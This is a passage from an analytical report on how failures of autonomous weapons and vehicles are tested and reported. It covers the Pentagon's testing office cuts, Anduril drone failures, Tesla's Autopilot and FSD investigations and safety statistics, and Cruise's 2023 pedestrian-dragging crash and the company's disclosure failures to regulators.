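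Official auditors and testers accept the principle. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon rewrite its policies to involve testers in planning from the start, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the thirteen recommendations and partly agreed with five. In a classified March 2025 report, GAO had also urged the Navy to develop drones iteratively. Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach* reports that more than a year later, the Navy had not fully carried out the advice.

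The principle is sound, but it justifies confidence only if someone records the failure, finds the cause, changes the machine and repeats the test before troops depend on it. The repeat test can take many runs. Suppose a drone crashes on one launch in ten, and after a repair it flies ten times without crashing. If the repair had achieved nothing, there would be about a 35 per cent chance of ten clean flights (0.9^10). It takes 29 clean flights in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

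Of Anduril's products, Fury fits the argument best. Its engine trouble appeared on the ground, where testers ought to find such problems. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that the jet has since fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. Firing at a simulated target doesn't show whether the missile would have hit a real aircraft, but the programme did move on to a harder test after the failure.

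After a Ghost X reconnaissance drone failed on video, Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said that it had fixed the problem. According to DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025), an Army major whose division used the drone said that it still needed better "power management in extreme cold". The rotor repair may well have worked, but the cold-weather problem was a separate fault.

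The July collision is a poor example of a failure caused by pushing boats to their limits to see what would break, because the organizers had designed that test to showcase the Pentagon's best boats.

The argument is weakest for Altius drones. Anduril sent about 100 of them to Ukraine in 2023, and soldiers used them in combat. The soldiers found the problems so serious that they stopped using them in 2024, and they had not fielded them again by late 2025. In March 2025, Britain announced a £30 million contract to send Ukraine more of them. The crashes in Florida followed eight months later.

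Britain appears to have bought the drones regardless of the earlier results, but other explanations are possible. It bought them for Ukraine's navy to use over the Black Sea, which is a different job from hitting targets on the front line, and Anduril may have improved the drone in the meantime. Critics point out that 96 per cent of the million drones Ukraine sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, but that figure reflects price and supply as well as quality. A better test would be to fly the current Altius under the conditions in which the earlier one failed, including jamming, and have someone other than Anduril report the results.

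### What the test office does

In the United States, that someone is often the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official whose office has the same name. Congress created the post in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, give this history in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

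Operational tests check whether troops can carry out a mission with a weapon in conditions close to combat, whereas other tests check whether it meets its technical specification. Much of the office's work therefore concerns Pinch's question about similarity. The office reviews the plans for operational tests and can reject one that leaves out important threats or terrain. After the tests, it reports to Congress and the defence secretary on whether the weapon is effective, whether it is reliable and usable enough to be "suitable", and whether it would survive an attack. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans and published 43 reports in the year to September 2025.

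The director works for the Pentagon but doesn't manage the programmes that the office judges. The Army's study of Patriot had no such distance.

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and told contracting officials to end its outside support within a week. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth wrote that these functions made it harder for the Pentagon to get the best systems to troops quickly, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

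The office had 94 staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so a reduction to 45 is a cut of slightly more than half. The cut is larger, at 76 per cent, by GAO's count of authorized civilian posts, filled or not, which fell from 126 to 30.

Former defence officials conceded that the order might speed up weapons delivery. But they objected that it risked removing a critical independent check, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Warren and Norcross asked what analysis was behind the cuts, and wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had still not provided any.

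By then GAO had audited the results. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They had just lost many colleagues and had reason to stress the damage, but other findings do not depend on their opinion. For example, stopping the support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

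The test office's oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173 in a single year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's explanation, which does not attribute the whole drop to staff cuts. Some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

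For drones, the larger gap may be in how the Pentagon buys them. Its "middle tier" is a fast route for building prototypes and fielding them early. Warren and Norcross, citing GAO, report that the test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs in February 2026. The office's staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

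The cuts could not plausibly have caused the 2025 failures. The Lattice boats went idle in the same month as the order, and the July collision came weeks after it, too soon for a smaller test office to have affected how the boats were built. But the smaller office leaves fewer people outside the programmes to check whether fixes for such failures work.

### What its reports could say about autonomous systems

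The office had begun preparing to test these weapons before the cuts. In December 2024 it issued the Pentagon's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to the January 2025 annual report described work with maritime autonomy specialists on how to test autonomous vessels.

It had few results to report, though. One programme it followed was the Army's Air Launched Effects, small drones that aircraft release to act as decoys or find enemy defences. Anduril was a contractor, and an Altius canister carried the drone on the aircraft. DOT&E's *Future Unmanned Aircraft System* reported that the programme had cancelled an operational demonstration in 2024 because of "unspecified issues with the system". In a vendor-led flight test that September, the drone launched from a helicopter, accepted new tasks and landed itself. The office concluded that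 there had been too little operational testing to judge, even provisionally, whether the system was effective. The Army postponed the demonstration to the summer of 2026.

The next annual report, published in March 2026, has entries on Air Launched Effects and two larger naval drones, but none specifically on the Navy's drone boats or on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the programme to which Fury belongs. For one of the naval drones, the MQ-25 refuelling aircraft, DOT&E noted that it had not observed the prototype's tests and that production delays had made the original test schedule obsolete.

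The report gives more detail about what testers need: ranges where many unmanned systems can operate together safely, a credible simulated range for autonomous systems, and more people who understand software integration and data analysis. The office also said it planned to study the effect of recent cuts to the testing workforce.

Across all kinds of weapons, ten of the year's 28 evaluations lacked enough data for a full assessment. The office judged the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36 per cent) fully effective, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. If the true rate were still 53 per cent, four or fewer of 11 systems would be found fully effective about one time in five, so the drop isn't strong evidence that weapons got worse.

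On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to its annual reports, which went back 25 years. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since AI makes it much easier to combine findings scattered across thousands of pages. But the reports were already unclassified, and the law requires the office to give Congress a version free of security restrictions. The watchdog group POGO (2026), which argues that the removal appears illegal, found the files still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August and put copies on its own site. By the end of the month, Defense News reported that readers needed a military access card to open the official files.

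## Tesla's driver assistance and the promise of the next version

American car makers certify their own vehicles, so their cars don't go through a check like the one the Pentagon's test office makes before troops depend on a weapon. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, mostly investigates cars already on the road and can press a maker to recall them if it finds a defect. Tesla, the electric-car company run by Elon Musk, can carry out many recalls by sending new software to the cars.

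Tesla has offered two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also follows a route through city streets, making turns and responding to traffic lights. Both need a human to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. The software may fail to detect a stopped truck and so give no warning. A driver who has had nothing to do for hours may then have only a second or two to react.

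### A decade of dates

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full autonomy, and it began selling Full Self-Driving (FSD) before the software was ready. Musk has promised investors full autonomy every year for a decade, according to a Reuters investigation (2026) that documents the promises from 2025 on.

| When | What Musk promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
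| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020, but let a few owners try FSD on city streets |
| January 2025 | Robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 | Tesla launched on time, with human monitors in the cars |
| July 2025 | A service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin had about 50 robotaxis in May 2026 |
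| November 2025 | Owners could text while driving within "the next month or two" | Six months later, Tesla still required them to supervise |
| January 2026 | A fleet of 500 would double every month | The fleet was about 1,000 in October 2026 |

The October figure is an estimate in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Doubling 500 nine times would have given 256,000. The 500 was wrong because it included cars in the San Francisco Bay Area that had human drivers.

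Meanwhile, the product improved. By the end of 2022, any North American owner who had paid for FSD could use it on city streets. In early 2024, version 12 replaced most of the hand-written rules for city driving with a neural network trained on video, and Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name that spring. FSD can now handle many situations, sometimes for long periods. But the improvement was uneven. Screens in a Tesla office in Utah showed how far cars went between driver interventions, and a former employee told Reuters that this distance moved "up and down like the stock market".

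### The recall and the crashes after it

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 as unrelated or too poorly documented, and sorted the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the Tesla hit something in front of it although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 111, the driver switched off the automatic steering by accident and the car left the road. In the remaining 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface. At least 13 fatal crashes involved misuse that NHTSA considered foreseeable. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive while it did much of the driving.

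In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more effective and showed more clearly which mode the car was in. The update reached 99 per cent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and, on the same day, opened a recall query to check whether the update had fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out further updates for what looked like the same problems, without making them part of the recall.

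Those 20 crashes prove that the remedy did not end the problem, but determining whether crashes became rarer would require the miles driven before and after. NHTSA's own test is better evidence. With the camera obscured, its testers were "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This result covers only one condition, but one the update might have been expected to improve. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in autonomous-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis supported the remedy.

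The query was still open in May 2026. By then Tesla had stopped fitting Autopilot to new cars, so NHTSA's eventual answer will concern a product that Tesla no longer sells but many people still drive. (In November 2026 NHTSA also opened a recall query into Waymo's fix for robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, according to CBT News.)

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

FSD relies on cameras alone, and sun glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. Tesla's software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software warned the driver only just before impact or not at all.

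The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it the following June and began work on a better detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, this update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In April 2025 Tesla told investors that a breakthrough it called "direct photon counting" had eliminated the glare problem. Eleven months later NHTSA still did not know which cars had it. In July 2026 the agency asked for test results and for the records behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document from Tesla, which had begun dropping radar from its cars in 2021 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

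A second investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes with FSD on. When it opened, Reuters (2025) reported 58 complaints and other reports, including 14 crashes. Tesla later asked for more time to answer NHTSA's questions because staff still had 8,313 records to read by hand (NHTSA, 2026).

| Subject | Opened | Crashes | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver attention | 2021 | 467 relevant, at least 13 fatal | Closed in April 2024, after the recall |
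| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | 20 at opening | Open in May 2026 |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 9, one fatal | Upgraded in March 2026, open in July |
| FSD and traffic laws | October 2025 | 14 at opening | Open in May 2026 |

Software updates helped persuade NHTSA to close an investigation in April 2026 into a feature that lets owners move a car remotely. Tesla had updated the software to better detect obstacles and camera blockages, but the agency also cited how rare and minor the incidents were, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

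### Blaming the driver

Tesla's website warns that FSD requires "active driver supervision", and the company has often cited such warnings when people sued it after serious crashes. Its defence is that the drivers didn't follow instructions. The 211 frontal crashes give this some support, since an attentive driver could have avoided them or made them less severe. But NHTSA concluded from the same crashes that if hundreds of drivers stop paying attention in the same way, a designer should expect it.

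In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent at fault for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida in April 2019 with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

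Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A verdict about one crash in 2019 is little evidence of how often Autopilot fails. It is relevant here because the jury accepted the compliance defence only in part, holding Tesla partly to blame even though McGee broke the rules.

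Tesla's executives have also weakened this defence. In July 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, compared FSD to a personal chauffeur for about $3.33 a day. That November, Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text and drive. After such statements, Tesla should expect customers to look at their phones. NHTSA also suspects that, in the poor-visibility crashes, some drivers did not know that FSD could no longer see properly.

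### Miles per crash

Tesla's other main defence is its safety statistics. For much of 2025, its executives said FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind the figures, and ten considered the figures misleading marketing.

One error inflated Tesla's claimed safety advantage by a factor of about three. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with a national figure for all crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using only airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using Autopilot or FSD went about three times as far between such crashes as the average vehicle.

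Even the figure of three is unproven and may be too generous. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of most makes have safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla also leaves out crashes in which the driver switched FSD off more than five seconds beforehand, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and people use FSD mostly on motorways, which can make it look safer than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers crash once in 5 million miles on motorways and once in 1 million elsewhere, and that FSD is exactly as safe as they are on each. If 80 per cent of FSD miles are on motorways, FSD will average one crash in about 2.8 million miles. If only 30 per cent of all driving is on motorways, the average for all driving will be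 one in about 1.3 million. FSD will then look about twice as safe, even though it is no safer on either type of road. Drivers add to the effect when they switch FSD off in difficult traffic, because the hardest miles then count as manual driving.

In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot's miles from the calculation and lowered its claim to seven times safer, but kept the mismatched crash definitions. Koopman called the new report "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. By July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, had said that FSD went twice as far between collisions as manual driving, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. If the manual miles were also in Teslas, comparing cars of similar age removed most of the advantage. The choice of roads could account for the rest.

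Tesla says it filtered the data as little as possible, and that the assumptions it could not avoid could raise or lower the national average. It notes that an estimated 60 per cent of property-damage crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. This is a fair point, but probably a weaker one for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

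Tesla has given European regulators a fuller case in *Article 39*, a page of evidence that reports 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight countries without a collision due to FSD. It also reports more than 230,000 encounters with features such as crosswalks and roundabouts on fixed routes, with no safety-critical events. The fixed routes are an advance because Tesla can repeat them with each version. The mileage is weaker evidence about serious crashes. Tesla's sevenfold claim implies that average drivers have a major collision about every 760,000 miles, so they would have roughly a one-in-three chance of driving 793,000 miles without one.

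A fair comparison would use the same definition of a crash, the same kinds of road and cars of similar age. To account for drivers who switch FSD off, researchers could count all the driving in cars that have it, whether on or off, and compare that with similar cars that lack it. They would need crash details and mileage, but NHTSA's crash-reporting rule does not require companies to report mileage, and Senator Markey's office (2026) complains that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) were still reconstructing fatal crashes from these redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

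### The robotaxis

By November 2026, Tesla was operating robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and they had driven more than 3.3 million miles without a human supervisor. This is the best evidence that Musk's promises had some basis.

It is less clear how far the evidence extends beyond those cities. Musk said in January 2025 that the technology did not need detailed local maps. Former employees told Reuters that staff had filmed the Austin zone for months and trained the software on its streets. They were describing their own work, though their job was to review video clips, and watching the system's mistakes every day may have led them to think it worse than it is. If they are right about the preparation, a good record in Austin predicts less than Musk implied about a city where Tesla has not done this work.

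In September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified it. Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that four happened in driverless service at about five miles an hour or less, and that the two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. Without the Cybercabs' mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate.

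The 3.3 million miles driven are also too few to show whether the service is safe. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so even an average human driver would be very unlikely to cause a death over 3.3 million. A single bad crash can still matter a great deal to a robotaxi company. Cruise, a rival, lost its permits after one in 2023.

### When a new version replaces the old evidence

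Tesla has since replaced the FSD software that was in use during crashes in 2023, which makes its defence that newer versions have fixed the problem unusually hard to answer. But a fault can easily survive an update, so the older evidence should not be dismissed for its age until someone has repeated the test that the old version failed.

The 12 billion miles that Elluswamy cited include miles driven on every earlier version of FSD. If Tesla discounts crashes because they happened on older versions, it should also discount the crash-free miles driven on those versions.

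Tesla could also judge a new version fairly quickly. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the company's rate as one major collision per 5.3 million miles. Owners drove about 3.8 billion miles with FSD between February and July 2026, which at that rate means around 140 major collisions a month. If most cars received an update at once, Tesla could detect a change of about a quarter in the collision rate within a month or so, provided people kept driving on the same mix of roads. Outsiders can't do this without Tesla's data. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage by driving mode, comparisons between versions, and its definition of "regressions", which engineers normally use to mean things an update has made worse.

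There has never been a fixed pass-or-fail test for FSD. Tesla has said that full autonomy depends on reliability far beyond that of human drivers, shown over billions of miles. Its customers have driven that far, but the company and its critics disagree on how to measure reliability. Without a fixed test, real progress between versions could make each new promise look plausible, even after Musk had missed the previous deadline.

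But Musk's dates have usually been too early, often by years. That is a reason to doubt the next one, however good the new software is, though not to dismiss it. Tesla did launch its service in Austin by June 2025, as he had predicted that January. His prediction six months later, that the service would reach half the country by the end of the year, was wrong.

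## Cruise's 2023 crash and the loss of its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, lost its California permits three weeks after a single crash, while Tesla has kept selling driver assistance through hundreds of crashes. Cruise's executives made familiar arguments: another driver had caused the crash, the situation was an edge case, and a software update had removed the fault. All three were at least partly true, but Cruise still lost the permits, partly because it had not told regulators plainly what its car did after hitting someone.

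The crash is unusually well documented because Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's behaviour. Koopman (2024) combined their findings in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that both investigations showed Cruise in the best possible light.

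### The crash and the dragging

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. The light turned green and both set off. On the far side of the junction, a woman walked into the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

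| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking |
| 0.78 before | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi's software sent its first braking command |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then ran over her |
| 1.8 after | The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then began to pull over |
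| 8.8 after | It stopped again, about 20 feet further on, with her still underneath |

After a collision, the software either made an emergency stop or pulled over, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was so close to the car that the laser sensors used for tracking could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and responded by pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

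The car moved off at up to 7.7 mph while one of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. It stopped only because her body made its wheels turn unevenly, which set off a general fault response. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

The Nissan's driver fled, and the police found that driver most at fault. Cruise maintained that its car could not have avoided the pedestrian, and its January 2024 summary of the findings still called the impact unavoidable.

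Exponent's figures show that the robotaxi would have stopped before reaching the pedestrian if its software had triggered the brakes as soon as she landed in its lane. The software took about half a second longer. No human could have reacted immediately either, so Cruise has a point if the robotaxi is judged by the standard of a human driver.

But a driver could also have reacted earlier, when the Nissan hit her. Exponent judged that this would probably not have helped, because drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and then need just over a second to brake. Those times add up to more than the 2.9 seconds available, but a braking car covers much less ground than one at full speed. The robotaxi travelled about 77 feet between the two impacts. A driver who responded in 2 seconds would have needed roughly 70 feet to stop, while one who took 3 seconds would have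 hit her before touching the brake. An alert driver who recognized the danger might barely have stopped in time, though many would not have.

Koopman also objects to what the robotaxi did before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking her through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that other people will always cause accidents, and a robotaxi must respond reasonably to nearly all of them.

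There is no similar excuse for the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. A remote operator connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have made the car wait for a remote operator's confirmation.

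### What Cruise told people the next day

Cruise had some reason to feel wronged. Early news reports blamed only the robotaxi, and the fire department's statement mentioned no other car. Cruise had a video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. Just after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement telling reporters that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was misleading.

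At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on the company's internal chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Senior leaders discussed the dragging three hours later and decided not to change the public statement. Staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a "complete stop". The public learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician about it.

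Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging and then answer questions. Employees described this as letting "the video speak for itself". More than 100 of them had heard about the dragging before the main meetings, and it appears as the "biggest issue" in notes from one preparatory session.

| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | Whether they learned of the dragging that day |
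|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that left out the dragging, and the "complete stop" line | No |
| NHTSA | The full video, which kept freezing; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | Only from the copy |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | The full video with glitches, according to most Cruise staff present; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | Not from Cruise |
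| California Public Utilities Commission, which lets robotaxis charge fares | A phone call; Cruise says it offered the video, and the official who took the call denies it | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without glitches | Yes, and they asked about it |

The plan worked in the one meeting where the video played properly. A Cruise employee who first saw it there recalled thinking, "what the hell, why is the car moving again".

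But Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports, an omission that internet problems could not explain. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its one-day report, and in its ten-day report it said there were no updates. A paralegal prepared both with little supervision, although senior staff had to approve the first.

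Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment", a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators, and argued that Cruise was unlikely to have sent the full video to one regulator while hiding it from another. NHTSA's later consent order supports part of this argument by confirming that the agency had the video before Cruise filed the one-day report.

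However, Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. It also recorded second-hand accounts of an employee saying "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission concerns the written report rather than the meetings, and companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial, but it still makes it hard to keep treating the report's omission as an oversight.

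Luu, who summarized Quinn Emanuel's report, sees conduct like this as normal in technology companies, and the scandal as a clash with the culture of safety-critical industries. That would fit Vaughan's account of NASA, in which competent people contribute to disaster by following the habits of their workplace.

### One crash in 5 million miles

On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked senior leaders whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The company said it was the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of driving.

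This is Downer's relevance defence, and Vogt used it before anyone had worked out how rare such an event was. Cruise took about three weeks to estimate this by searching its driving data and simulating similar situations. On 26 October it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which recalled the software in 950 cars, gives this estimate and calls the crash a "singular incident".

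The fleet had driven about 5 million miles, so the crash came early even at the higher of the two rates. At that rate, one event per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in 5 million is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent, so an early crash isn't very surprising. At one per 100 million, the chance is about 5 per cent. Cruise may have been unlucky, or its estimate may have been too optimistic. The crash alone is not enough to tell which, since one event in 5 million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how closely Cruise's simulations matched real streets, which is again Pinch's question about similarity.

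Even if the estimate was right, an event that is rare per mile can still happen often in a large fleet, and Cruise was hoping to expand. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 35 million miles a year. At Cruise's rates, they would have a collision of this kind between once every three years and three or four times a year.

A low rate for one fault is also weak evidence of how safe a car is overall. Suppose a robotaxi has 20 unrelated faults, each of which causes a serious collision once in 50 million miles. The car will average one serious collision every 2.5 million miles, even though its maker can truthfully call each fault an edge case. Earlier in 2023, Cruise had filed another recall report that used the same phrase, "singular incident", and said that the issue would not recur after a software update. Both incidents may well have been singular, but they happened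 within a year of each other.

Cruise fixed the October fault with a software update. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still after hitting the woman. Replaying the original failure is the right place to start, but the update changed only what a car did after a collision. NHTSA had opened its investigation over how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians in general, including two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The update was also never fully tested on the road. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) dates the restart of supervised driving to 14 May 2024. A human supervisor could have stopped the car whether or not the update worked, and Cruise never went back to carrying passengers without a supervisor.

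### Suspension and fines

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October 2023, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). According to its order, it did so because the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether others in the fleet could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Vogt phoned the head of the DMV that morning to plead for more time. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city.

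Vogt resigned, one of eleven departing employees who had been involved in briefing regulators, and in December Cruise cut its workforce by 24 per cent. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). The criminal case cost another $500,000. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years if Cruise cooperated, set up a safety compliance programme and reported to them annually. Cruise had also offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle a case in which it could have been fined $1.5 million (Fortune, 2024).

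In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM had put billions of dollars into Cruise, so the fines are very unlikely to have determined GM's decision.

### Crash, concealment or cost

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was arguably a bigger reason for the shutdown than the crash. The timing gives this some support. On the morning after the crash, the DMV's director came to Cruise's office to discuss expanding the fleet. By 16 October DMV officials were accusing Cruise of misleading them, and eight days later they suspended the permits.

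But the DMV learned of the dragging and of Cruise's silence about it at around the same time, so the timing doesn't show which one led to the suspension. Dragging an injured person would have worried a regulator even if the company had been candid. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October and grounded its own cars, the DMV might have settled for something milder than a suspension, as it had two months earlier.

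In August 2023, a week after the Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Cruise's service, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, and the robotaxi's passenger was among the injured. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. Cruise cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews. San Francisco had asked the commission to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before letting them expand, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). This history probably left Cruise with little goodwill to draw on later.

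Complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have contributed to the dragging. Koopman suggests that they could have encouraged Cruise to design cars that pulled over as quickly as possible after a collision. Koopman is guessing at the engineers' motives, but the explanation is plausible.

Cost is the best explanation for the final closure. By December 2024 Cruise was driving again under supervision and had settled with NHTSA and the prosecutors, and no regulator was forcing GM to close it. The crash and the concealment still made the business more expensive to continue, because Cruise had paid for engineers and cars for more than a year without carrying passengers in driverless cars, while its competitors kept expanding. GM moved the remaining work towards driver assistance for its own cars.

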